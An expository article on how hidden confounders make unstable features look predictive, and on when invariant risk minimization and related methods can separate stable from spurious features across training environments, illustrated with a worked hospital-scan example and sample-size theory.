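# Confounded features in training data: when a learner can tell stable from unstable features

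## How confounding makes an unstable feature look predictive

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate, even if neither affects the other. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and swimming, so ice-cream sales and drownings rise in the same weeks. Ice-cream sales would therefore predict drownings reasonably well, until something other than the weather changed sales, such as a price cut in January. The same problem arises in machine learning. A model learns from examples, each of which pairs features (measurements of a patient, the pixels of an image, the words of a text) with a label, the thing to predict. Any feature that correlates with the label can lower the model's error on those examples, whatever the reason for the correlation. A confounder that nobody recorded is called a hidden confounder, and a learner cannot simply correct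 for it.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a rule based on the colour of the ground does well on the training photographs but fails on a cow at the beach. If the photographs came from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass would be strong in both countries but not equally strong. The shape of a cow would be the same in both.

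Each country here is an environment, meaning one source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of features and labels. Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025) list location, time and experimental conditions among the differences that can separate environments in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*. According to *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), the study design determines in advance how the data are divided into environments. A feature, or a set of features, is stable if the distribution of the label given that feature or set is the same in every environment, and unstable if that distribution changes. Papers also call stable features invariant and unstable features spurious.

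The standard way to train a model is pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits one model to the combined data of all environments by minimising the average error, without regard to which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that practitioners often also shuffle the data on purpose. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, for example, were written by different people under different conditions, and its makers carefully mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. Shuffling makes test scores look better but discards the record of what varied from writer to writer. Users usually want good out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy in an environment that played no part in training (or low error, where the label is a number). Arjovsky and colleagues set a stricter target, which is minimising the largest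 error over every environment that could arise.

### Where misleading correlations come from

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish three ways a feature can mislead: it may share a hidden common cause with the label, the label may cause it, or data selection may create the correlation.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book reviews may also get more votes. Product type is then a common cause of tone and votes. A model that isn't given the product type can still use tone as a proxy, an observed variable that carries information about an unobserved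 cause. On a site that sells few books, tone would no longer be a useful proxy.

Some features are predictive because the label causes them. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which one feature, X₁, causes the label, and a second, X₂, is the label plus noise of variance 1. Least squares, the usual method of fitting a line, gives X₂ most of the weight. If the noise in the label has variance 10, the weights are 0.91 for X₂ and 0.09 for X₁; with variance 20 they are 0.95 and 0.05. An effect of the label can easily be a better predictor than its cause, because the effect also carries the part of the label that the cause does not explain.

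Selection can make a feature predict the label even when neither causes the other. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set that contains only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then horror is correlated with high ratings in the training set, but not among films in general. Arjovsky and colleagues also treat the correlation between cows and grass as an effect of selection.

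The right remedy depends on how the misleading correlation arose. In the causal graphs that Kaur and colleagues consider, if the label and the misleading attribute share a common cause, the label's causal features are statistically independent of the attribute. If the label produced the attribute, or selection tied the two together, that independence holds only among examples with the same label. Kaur and colleagues prove that a method that always enforces the same independence condition must fail on some dataset. They also find that observed data alone cannot always reveal how the correlation arose, so someone has to know how the data were generated. A method that compares environments requires less knowledge, but the misleading correlation must vary between environments while something else stays the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) builds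 text datasets that meet this condition for all three origins.

### A worked example

The common cause allows a calculation small enough to do by hand. Suppose that Y is the length of a patient's stay in hospital, x the severity of the illness on admission, and U the patient's frailty, which nobody writes down. Doctors notice frailty, however, and it affects how many scans they order. Measure everything as a deviation from its average and let

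Y = x + U + e  and  s = cU + h.

Here s is the number of scans, e is chance variation in the length of stay and h is chance variation in the number of scans. Each hospital has its own c, which measures how strongly its doctors react to frailty. Scans have no effect on the length of stay. The variables x, U, e and h are independent, and x, U and h each have variance 1. The stable feature is x, the unstable feature is s, the hidden confounder is U, and each hospital is an environment. Grunenwald and colleagues use the same structure with yes-or-no variables. In their version, a hidden U has a fixed influence on the label, and a marker in the text copies U with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.

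Take one hospital first. Because x is independent of s, least squares gives x its correct coefficient of 1, and what remains is to guess U from s. The best coefficient for s is its covariance with Y divided by its own variance. The only ingredient that s and Y share is U, so the covariance is c. The variance of s is c² + 1. The coefficient is therefore

c/(c² + 1),

which gives 0.5 for a hospital with c = 1 and 2/5 = 0.4 for one with c = 2.

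Pooling equal numbers of patients from these two hospitals gives an average covariance of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and an average variance of (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, so the pooled coefficient of s is 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. A model that used only x would leave all of U unexplained, so its average squared error would exceed the unavoidable error from the noise e by 1. Including s reduces this excess to 1 − 1.5²/3.5 = 0.36. By any ordinary standard s is an excellent feature, since it removes almost two thirds of the excess error. It would do the same for new patients from the same two hospitals, so an ordinary test set would not reveal a problem.

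At a third hospital, doctors spare frail patients further scans, and c = −1. The pooled model predicts better health for patients with few scans, who here tend to be the frail ones. Using the number of scans removed most of the error in training, but here it more than doubles the error beyond e, which is (1 + 0.43)² + 0.43² = 2.22 for the pooled model and 1 for the model that uses only x.

The pooled model can do worse than the x-only model even when c keeps the same sign. It beats the x-only model when c is between about 0.23 and 4.4, and loses outside that range. At c = 5 the doctors react so strongly to frailty that a weight of 0.43 on the scans is too large, and the error is 1.49. The x-only model has an error of 1 for every c. Any model that gives s a fixed nonzero weight has an error that grows without limit as c moves far from zero. Arjovsky and colleagues call the stable rule the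 best one in the sense that it minimises the worst-case error.

The worst case may not be the right one to plan for. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the cows and camels example, with the expected background behind 95% of the animals in one environment and 70% in the other. A model that ignores the background is safest if the pattern may reverse, but it may lose accuracy in any new environment where the usual background still appears with the animal more than half the time. Similarly, in the scan example, a hospital chain that knew c was between 1 and 2 at all its branches would be wrong to discard s.

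### Strength and spread

Two properties of the scans are easy to confuse. Confounding strength is how strongly the unstable feature is associated with the label on average across the training environments, and spread is how much that association varies between environments. In the example, the strength is considerable and the spread is slight. The coefficient is 0.5 in one hospital and 0.4 in the other, a difference that an analyst would likely attribute to chance.

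Gu and colleagues define strength and spread separately. They measure strength as the average, over environments, of the covariance between a feature and the part of the label that the stable features don't explain. If this average isn't zero, including the feature biases the model. For the scans, it is 1.5. They assess spread by asking whether the regression coefficients differ between at least two environments whenever such a feature is among the predictors. If the coefficients do differ, unlimited data would expose the feature.

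With a weight of b on s, the pooled error beyond e is 1 − 3b + 3.5b². The 3 is twice the average covariance and the 3.5 is the average variance. Nothing else about the two hospitals enters the formula, so any other collection of hospitals with the same two averages would yield the same model, however much the hospitals differed. For small b the term −3b dominates, so putting a little weight on s always lowers the error, and lowers it more when the confounding is stronger. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves more generally that regression with many features involves a trade-off between the spurious correlation a model absorbs and its test loss, so absorbing some can improve performance on data like the training data.

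Changing the training hospitals shows how much strength and spread can differ. The first row below is the original example. The second and third rows each pair a hospital where c = 2 with one where the reaction to frailty is much weaker, in the usual direction in the second row and in the opposite direction in the third.

| c in the two training hospitals | Coefficient of s in each | Pooled coefficient of s | Training error beyond e | Error beyond e at c = −1 |
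|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 2.22 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.12 |
| 2 and −0.5 | 0.40 and −0.40 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 1.60 |

In the second row, doctors at one hospital react four times as strongly as doctors at the other, yet the two coefficients are identical because c/(c² + 1) takes the same value at 2 and at ½. An analyst who compared the regressions would conclude that the scans are perfectly stable. To expose an unstable feature, environments have to differ in a way that changes the relationship between feature and label. In the third row, the coefficients have opposite signs, so the instability is easy to see. The opposite signs also partly cancel in the average, which reduces the weight that pooled training gives s, but that weight is still 0.24.

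A model's errors can vary between environments, as its coefficients can. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) define the pooled risk for a pair of environments as the sum of a model's errors in the two, and the risk difference as one error minus the other. Ordinary least squares minimises the first without constraining the second. In the original example, the pooled model has an error beyond e of 0.51 at the hospital with c = 1 and 0.20 at the one with c = 2, whereas the x-only model has an error of 1 at both. Even in the second row of the table, where the coefficients agree, the errors are 0.80 and 0.20.

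A gap of this kind is only a warning, because a perfectly stable model would also show one if e had more chance variation at one hospital. The risk difference also doesn't lead directly to the right answer. The estimator that Berarducci and colleagues build on it looks for the point where the difference stops changing as the coefficients change, and for the two original hospitals that point gives s a weight of 1/3. They state that a causal reading also requires whatever the causal model leaves unexplained to have the same average product with each feature in both environments. For the scans that product is c, which differs between the hospitals, so the condition fails.

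A learner can tell stable from unstable features only if its training environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the clue into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM searches for a function Φ that condenses the features into a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total error. Without the error criterion, IRM could choose a representation that discards everything, since that meets the condition trivially.

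A learner can need a representation that combines features, rather than just a list of features to keep, because features that are unstable individually can be stable together. In an example from Bounos and colleagues, a confounder Z correlates with the label Y to a degree that depends on the environment. One feature is Z plus noise, and the other is Y − Z plus noise. Each is unstable by itself, but Z cancels when they are added, leaving Y plus noise. Deleting the first feature would therefore be a mistake, even though it predicts Y only through the confounder, because it is needed to remove Z from the second.

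As stated, IRM requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is rarely practical. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the strict condition with a penalty. In this version, IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier shrinks to a multiplication by a number w, fixed at 1. Training then minimises

Σₖ [ Rₖ(Φ) + λ · (dRₖ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where the sum runs over the training environments k, Rₖ is the error in environment k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative answers a simple question: would it help, in this environment, to scale all predictions up or down a little? If so, the predictor is not optimal there, and the square of the derivative adds to the cost. With λ = 0 only pooled training remains.

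For the pooled model of the hospitals, x + 0.43s, the derivative is −0.12 at c = 1 and +0.12 at c = 2, so larger predictions would reduce the error at the first hospital and smaller ones would reduce it at the second. Pooled training adds the two derivatives, which sum to zero, so the model stays where it is. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they cannot cancel, but the squares sum to only 0.03. Dropping s raises the summed error of the two hospitals by 1.29, so λ has to exceed about 43 before the objective ranks the x-only model above the pooled one. The penalty has to be this heavy because the confounding is strong and the spread is small.

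Even a heavy penalty is not enough with these two hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the penalty is zero for linear models, and both the x-only model and the blend 1.10x + 0.33s satisfy it. The blend's average training error beyond e is 0.40, compared with 1 for the x-only model, so IRMv1 selects it over the x-only model at any λ. At c = −1, the blend has an error of 1.90. If all the variables are normally distributed, the blend also meets the original IRM condition, because a given value of it implies the same expected length of stay at both hospitals, so the shortcut in the IRMv1 formula does not cause the problem. Data from a hospital with any third value of c would rule out the blend, which suggests that the number of environments matters as well as their variety.

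*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) also shows a weakness in the penalty itself, using a model with two binary features. The label is +1 or −1. A "digit" agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, and a "colour" agrees at a rate that varies. In the first case, the digit agrees 75% of the time, while the colour agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A predictor trained on the pooled data relies on the colour. In an environment where the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, this predictor has a loss of 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always outputting zero. IRM and its version with a simple multiplier both find the rule that uses only the digit, which has a loss of 0.375.

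In the next setup, the digit matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Full IRM again uses only the digit and has a loss of 0.18 in the reversed environment, compared with 0.28 for pooled training. The version with the multiplier also uses the colour and has a loss of 0.38, worse than pooled training. Its predictor outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when only the digit does. In both training environments the first output is slightly too high and the second too low, but the two errors cancel in the derivative with respect to the multiplier, so a single multiplier doesn't detect them. Full IRM rejects this predictor because it requires each output to correspond to the same average label in every environment.

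## Theory with unlimited data: how many environments, and how different

Suppose each hospital in the scan example supplied data on infinitely many patients. A learner would then know the exact joint distribution of features and label in every training environment, and chance could not make a stable feature look unstable. The stable features are identifiable if those distributions are consistent with only one set of stable features. Whether they are depends on how many environments there are and how they differ.

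At a hospital with reaction c, a predictor ax + bs passes the test behind IRMv1 (no rescaling of the prediction would reduce the error) when

a − a² − b² + bc − b²c² = 0.

For any blend in which b is not zero, the equation is quadratic in c, so at most two values of c solve it. A blend can therefore satisfy the equation at two hospitals, as 1.10x + 0.33s does at those with c = 1 and c = 2, but not at three hospitals with different values of c. If b is zero, the equation holds only for a = 1, which is the stable rule, and a = 0, which always predicts zero and has a larger error. Three hospitals with different values of c are therefore always enough to identify the stable rule in this example.

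Two hospitals can be enough if they differ in the right way. With c = 2 in one and c = −0.5 in the other, no blend with a nonzero b solves both equations, so IRM recovers the stable rule from these two alone. A large spread in c can replace an extra environment.

### The condition in the IRM paper

Arjovsky and colleagues extend this kind of counting to linear models with many features. In their setting the label is a weighted sum of stable features plus noise that is independent of them. The learner observes d numbers for each example, and these may be linear mixtures of stable and unstable features. It then looks for a linear representation Φ of rank r, meaning that Φ keeps r independent quantities. If such a representation passes the IRM test in every training environment, it also passes in every other possible environment, provided that the training environments are in "linear general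 position" and number more than

d − r + d/r.

General position rules out environments that merely repeat each other. Let X be the vector of observed features, ε the noise in the label and v any nonzero vector of d coefficients. Each environment gives a vector E[XXᵀ]v − E[Xε], which is the features' covariance with vᵀX minus their covariance with the noise. For every v, the vectors from all environments must span more than d − r dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset would fail, because they have the same distribution and so produce the same vector. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the covariance matrices violating this condition form a set of measure zero, so matrices drawn at random would almost never violate it.

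With 20 observed dimensions and a representation that keeps the 4 stable ones, the formula gives 20 − 4 + 5 = 21, so the theorem requires more than 21 environments. A representation that keeps a single quantity would need more than 39. The count is even less practical for images, where d is the number of pixels. For a 28 by 28 pixel image and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires more than 850 environments.

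The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the scan example, severity and scans are uncorrelated at every hospital, so no number of hospitals reaches general position for a representation of rank 1, yet three hospitals are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and report that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. They suspect that in those problems only the stable representation can give the same average label in both environments, but they have no theorem that describes when this happens.

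### A threshold for the number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask what happens when there are too few environments, which the original theorem leaves open. They study a classification model with a label of +1 or −1. Each stable feature equals the label times a fixed mean, plus normally distributed noise. The unstable features have the same form, but their means and noise level change between environments. The learner observes a mixture of these features, from which it could in principle recover each one.

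If the mixture is linear, whether IRM uses only stable features depends on the number of environments. If the environments outnumber the unstable dimensions and meet some further conditions, every IRM solution that predicts anything uses only stable features. If there are no more environments than unstable dimensions, and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features passes the IRM test and has a lower error than the best stable predictor. IRM selects the predictor with the lowest error among those that pass, so it selects one that uses unstable features.

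For example, suppose there is one stable feature with mean 1 and two unstable features, all with noise of variance 1. The unstable features have means 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other. Each is visibly unstable by itself, but their sum has a mean of 3 and the same noise in both environments. The best weight for the sum is therefore the same in both, so a learner cannot tell that the sum is unstable by comparing them.

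The proof generalises this trick. It requires a combination of unstable features whose mean, divided by its noise variance, is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation and each unstable dimension adds one unknown, so a solution exists as long as the equations don't outnumber the unknowns. In the small case, the sum would violate the equation added by a third environment in which both means are 2, because its mean there would be 4.

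Such a predictor can rely heavily on the unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, there is a predictor that passes the IRM test using unstable features alone. Under a mild condition on label balance, it beats the best stable predictor in every environment where its signal is stronger relative to the noise than the stable predictor's. In the small case with equally frequent labels, a predictor using the stable feature alone is wrong on 16% of examples, and one using the sum of the unstable features is wrong on 1.7%. The IRM solution uses both and is wrong on about 1%. If a new environment reversed the signs of the unstable means, to −1 and −2, that solution would be wrong on 93% of examples.

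Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran a simulation with 3 stable and 6 unstable dimensions. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features, and 99.8% using the unstable ones as long as the means of the unstable features kept their signs. With few environments, IRM performed like pooled training, and both failed badly when the signs were reversed. With more than 6 environments, IRM came close to the best stable predictor. In a few runs it did so with exactly 6, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that an optimiser can easily miss. IRM often collapsed to the pooled solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

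The threshold needs a correction when the noise level varies between environments. Suppose there is one stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one unstable feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. Although there are more environments than unstable dimensions, the blend of 2.41 times the stable feature plus the unstable one has the same optimal classifier in both environments. It misclassifies 9.6% of examples in the first and 6.9% in the second, compared with 16% for the stable feature alone. The theorem's further conditions exclude this case, but they also exclude every other case with exactly one more environment than unstable dimensions. A direct calculation shows that one more is enough if all environments have the same noise level, but if the levels differ, it generally takes two more. The blend of severity and scans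 that remains stable across two hospitals is a similar case, since the variance of the scans changes with c.

### Nonlinear representations

Counting equations works because a linear predictor has a limited number of coefficients. A neural network can use different rules in different regions of the feature space, and Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that does this. They draw a ball around the typical values of the unstable features in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside the balls and behaves like the pooled model outside them.

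In high dimensions, almost no training examples fall outside the balls. With 100 unstable dimensions, noise of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, the paper's bound puts the fraction outside at about 1 in 100,000. The IRM penalty depends on the square of this fraction, so the predictor looks almost perfectly stable. In a new environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like the pooled model. If the correlation has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on close to 97.5% of examples or more.

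More environments help here only if they roughly cover the range of environments that could occur later. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pooled training should then do well too, and conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement in the nonlinear case.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. The theorem proves only that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists. Training might not find it, and a network may well settle on a simpler function that ignores the unstable features everywhere. The strict form of IRM, which requires a penalty of exactly zero, would also reject this predictor. The construction does rule out a guarantee for flexible models based only on a small penalty in training. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried to extend their count to nonlinear representations but could not find a suitable version of general position.

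### Spread in every direction

Zhou and colleagues give a condition on the differences between environments that makes the stable features identifiable. Their model has d dimensions, k of them stable. The label is a weighted sum of the stable features plus noise, and each unstable feature is the label times a factor, plus noise of its own. Only the factors change between environments, and each environment has a list of d − k factors, one for each unstable feature. Subtracting one environment's list from another's gives a difference vector. If the difference vectors for all pairs of environments together span all d − k unstable dimensions, the stable features are identifiable, except in numerical coincidences that have probability zero.

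Any set of k directions other than the stable ones contains some unstable component. If the differences between environments span every unstable direction, this component must vary with the label differently in at least two environments. The distribution of the label given those k directions then differs between the two environments, unless several effects cancel exactly.

With |E| environments, the differences can span at most |E| − 1 dimensions, so the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. The three counts compare as follows for 20 dimensions, of which 4 are stable.

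| Source | Environments required | Count for 4 stable and 16 unstable dimensions | Can fewer be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | more than d − r + d/r | more than 21 | yes |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | more than the unstable dimensions | 17, or 18 if noise levels differ | not for IRM in their linear model |
| Zhou and colleagues | at least d − k + 1 | 17 | yes, if the unstable variation has a simpler structure |

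The last two counts agree but use different comparisons. IRM compares the average label for each value of the representation, while Zhou and colleagues compare the whole distribution of the label, including its variance, so their comparison can detect more. For example, the blend 1.10x + 0.33s predicts the same average stay at both hospitals, but its remaining error beyond e is 0.57 at c = 1 and 0.23 at c = 2, so comparing variances would reject it.

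A learner can have enough environments and still fail to tell stable from unstable features if the environments all differ in the same way. Suppose there are two unstable features, each equal to the label times a factor, plus noise. The factors are 2 and 1 in one environment, 3 and 2 in another, and 4 and 3 in a third. Three environments are enough by number, but the first feature minus the second equals the label plus noise in all of them, so this difference looks stable. If the factors in the last environment were 3 and 1 instead, the difference there would equal twice the label plus noise, and a learner could detect that it is unstable.

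Zhou and colleagues measure separation with γ, which here is the largest gap between environments in the factor of any single feature. It is 2 for the set that fails and only 1 for the set that works. They warn that a large γ does not guarantee that every unstable direction varies, so their formulas for sample size, which belong to the theory of limited data, add an assumption about the direction that varies least.

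If the factors have zero spread, meaning they are the same in every environment, no amount of data can help a learner tell stable from unstable features. The joint distribution of all features and the label is then the same in every environment too, so every set of features passes every comparison. In ten hospitals with c = 1, for example, the scans would always have a coefficient of 0.5. More patients would make that figure more precise, but could not show that it would reverse in a hospital with c = −1. This is true however strong the confounding is. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time in every training environment is as unidentifiable as one that agrees 55% of the time, although pooled training would rely on it far more.

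### Different environments that look alike

Environments can also differ even when the quantity that a method compares is the same in each. For example, the hospitals with c = 2 and c = 0.5 both have a coefficient of 0.4, but for different reasons. At c = 0.5 the scans contain little information about frailty, so their coefficient is small. At c = 2 they contain a lot, but each additional scan indicates a smaller increase in frailty.

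The information is in the errors instead. After a regression on severity and scans, frailty contributes 1/(c² + 1) to the unexplained variance, which is 0.2 at c = 2 and 0.8 at c = 0.5. If e has the same variance at both hospitals, a test of residual variances detects a difference between them, but a test of coefficients does not. Invariant causal prediction, a method that preceded IRM, makes this stricter comparison by searching for sets of features whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment.

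Arjovsky and colleagues object that the correct rule fails the stricter test when the noise in the label varies between environments. In their example, where one feature causes the label and another is an effect of it, the correct rule leaves an error variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. They designed IRM to tolerate such differences, which is why it compares only averages.

Unequal noise can even make the variance test choose the wrong features. Suppose e has a variance of 1 at the hospital with c = 2 and 0.4 at the one with c = 0.5. Regression on severity and scans then leaves a variance of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 at the first hospital and 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 at the second. Regression on severity alone leaves 2 and 1.4, so the test accepts the scans and rejects the stable rule. If all the variables are normally distributed, the length of stay given severity and scans has the same distribution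 at both hospitals, so only data from another hospital could show that the scans are unstable.

### Fewer environments at the price of more assumptions

The counts of 17 or more apply to learners that make few assumptions about how the environments differ. If the distribution of the stable features is the same in every environment, two environments can be enough.

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues with 16 unstable dimensions, the noise in those dimensions might have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Among examples with the label +1, the variance of any linear combination of the observed features then changes between the two environments by 3 times the sum of the combination's squared weights on the unstable features, so it stays the same only if all those weights are zero. A learner that compares variances within each label can therefore find the stable combinations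 from two environments, while IRM needs 18. Two published methods, invariant-feature subspace recovery and iterative feature matching, use comparisons of this kind.

The assumption fails easily in practice. If one hospital admits a wider mix of mild and severe cases than another, the distribution of severity differs between them, and the method could discard severity along with the scans. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise methods that match feature distributions for the same reason. In their example, the cause of the label varies more in one environment than in the other but affects the label in the same way in both.

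Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, instead assume at least one clean environment, where only the stable feature predicts the label. They also assume that the features are independent of each other and have the same variance in every environment. They state that IRM then discards every unstable feature, however many there are. This is because weight on an unstable feature only adds noise in the clean environment. A predictor with such weight can still pass the IRM test there, but only by giving the stable feature too little weight, and its total error is then larger than the stable rule's.

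This argument requires equal variances. In the scan example, a hospital with c = 0 is clean, since its doctors order scans without regard to frailty. But the variance of the scans depends on c. If the other hospital has c = 3, the blend 0.87x + 0.33s passes the IRM test at both hospitals. Its average training error beyond e is 0.63, versus 1 for the stable rule, so IRM selects the blend.

Another way to reduce the count is to assume that the learner observes the individual features rather than mixtures of them. It then has to choose among a finite number of feature sets. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* takes this approach and assigns a probability to each set. Its three examples with two features show what can still go wrong with two environments:

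- The first feature causes the label and the label causes the second feature. In both environments the label affects the second feature in the same way, so the first feature alone and the two together both look stable. In a third environment the second feature also depends directly on the first, and only the first feature alone still passes.
- Both features cause the label, but the second has the same distribution in both environments. The first feature alone therefore looks stable, because the contribution of the missing one never changes. A third environment shifts the second feature, and then only the two together pass.
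- The second feature depends on the first, with a slope of 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, and adds nothing about the label once the first is known. Including it does no harm until a third environment makes it depend on the label as well.

In the last example, the environments differ widely in how the two features relate to each other, and the relationship even reverses, but this doesn't show how the second feature would relate to the label in the third environment. The second example shows that adding an environment can keep a learner from discarding a stable feature, as well as expose an unstable one.

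In simulations with 200 examples per environment, the method split its probability between the two candidate sets when it had two environments, and put most of its probability on the right set when it had three. A user can see from the split that the data don't identify the right set, and that adding another environment might. A method that returns a single set would have hidden this ambiguity.

### Mixed data without environment labels

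All these results assume the learner knows which environment each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the learner needs this knowledge or some substitute for it.

One example has two binary features and a binary label. In the combined data, the first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time, and the two agreements are independent. Two explanations, each with two equally large environments, produce exactly this distribution. In the first, the first feature is stable at 75%, while the second agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the second feature is stable at 85%, while the first agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. A learner that sees only the combined data cannot tell which explanation is true, even with unlimited examples.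 Given the environment labels, IRM finds the stable feature in both cases.

The theorem extends this to any combined distribution. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as its stable features. Their proof reverses the roles of the features by drawing the unstable feature first, then the label from its distribution given that feature, and finally the stable feature from its distribution given the other two. The result has the same joint distribution as the original data, but the formerly unstable feature now causes the label. No method that uses only features and labels can be right about both processes.

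Methods that guess the environments from the data therefore depend on an assumption, even if it is unstated. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which divides the data using the errors of a first model. On images of coloured digits, EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy when the digit's shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when the colour was. IRM with the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases.

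Lin and colleagues propose instead using side information recorded with each example, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, searches for the division of the data by this information that makes the current features look as unstable as possible, and trains a model to do well despite that division. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if two conditions hold. First, the side information must add no information about the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every unstable feature, some division by the side information must change the feature's relation to the label.

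The first condition rules out anything that the label causes and anything that directly causes the label. In the hospital example, the date of admission could be used to divide the data if it affected the length of stay only through severity and if doctors' habits had changed over the years. The bill would not work because it depends on the length of stay. Patients with high bills stay longer than others of the same severity, so dividing by bill would make severity look unstable. Dividing the data by the label, or by a function of each example's features and label, can fail in the same way.

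Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on classifying land cover from satellite data, training outside Africa and testing in Africa. Pooled training was 58.3% accurate. ZIN reached 62.5% with climate records as side information and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate records to climate helping to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

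## Theory with limited data and computing time

Regression coefficients estimated from a limited number of patients differ between hospitals by chance. In the scan example, suppose all variables are normally distributed, e has variance 1 and each hospital supplies 100 patients. The true coefficients of the scans are 0.5 at the hospital with c = 1 and 0.4 at the one with c = 2. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the true difference. With about 400 patients per hospital, the true difference is two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

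For the hospitals with c = 2 and c = −0.5, whose coefficients are 0.4 and −0.4, about 11 patients each are enough. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of patients, a difference eight times as large would need 1/64 as many patients if the noise were the same. Here it needs about 1/38 as many, because the estimate at c = −0.5 is noisier.

### A critical sample size

Zhou and colleagues derive the same inverse-square rule for many features at once. They measure spread by γ, the separation parameter. To compute it, they fix the values of the stable features, average each unstable feature within each environment, and find the gap between its highest and lowest averages. They then take the largest gap over all unstable features, and γ is the root mean square of this largest gap over the possible values of the stable features. In their main model, γ reduces to the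 largest gap between environments in the factor that ties any one unstable feature to the label.

The critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C · k(d − k)/(E·γ²).

Here d is the number of observed dimensions, k the number of stable ones and E the number of training environments. The product k(d − k) counts the independent numbers needed to describe a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For example, describing a line through the origin in three dimensions takes 1 × 2 = 2 angles. The constant C depends on how noisy the label is, how much the variance differs between combinations of features, and how evenly the differences between environments cover the unstable directions. Zhou and colleagues do not compute C, so the formula is useful for comparing situations but not for planning an exact sample size.

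The theorem measures error by the squared distance between the estimated stable subspace and the true one. For a single stable direction, this is twice the squared sine of the angle between the two lines. If the number of examples per environment, n, is greater than 2n*, some estimator has an expected error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(n·E·γ²), so doubling n halves the bound. If n is less than n*/2, every estimator has an expected error above a fixed constant for at least one distribution that the model allows. Zhou and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the theorem is also compatible with an error that shrinks smoothly as n grows.

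For 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, k(d − k) is 64. Leaving out C, the formula gives these numbers of examples per environment:

| Environments | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 320 | 80 | 9 |
| 40 | 160 | 40 | 4 |

Doubling the number of environments, E, halves the number of examples needed from each, and doubling γ reduces it to a quarter. The total over all environments is 64/γ², so it falls as the environments become more varied but does not depend on E. It is 6,400 examples at γ = 0.1 and 178 at γ = 0.6, whether they come from 20 environments or 40.

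Confounding strength enters the formula only through C. Adding the same amount to a feature's factor in every environment strengthens the feature's association with the label but leaves γ unchanged. Pooled training would then rely on the feature more, but the differences between environments that could show it is unstable would be no larger.

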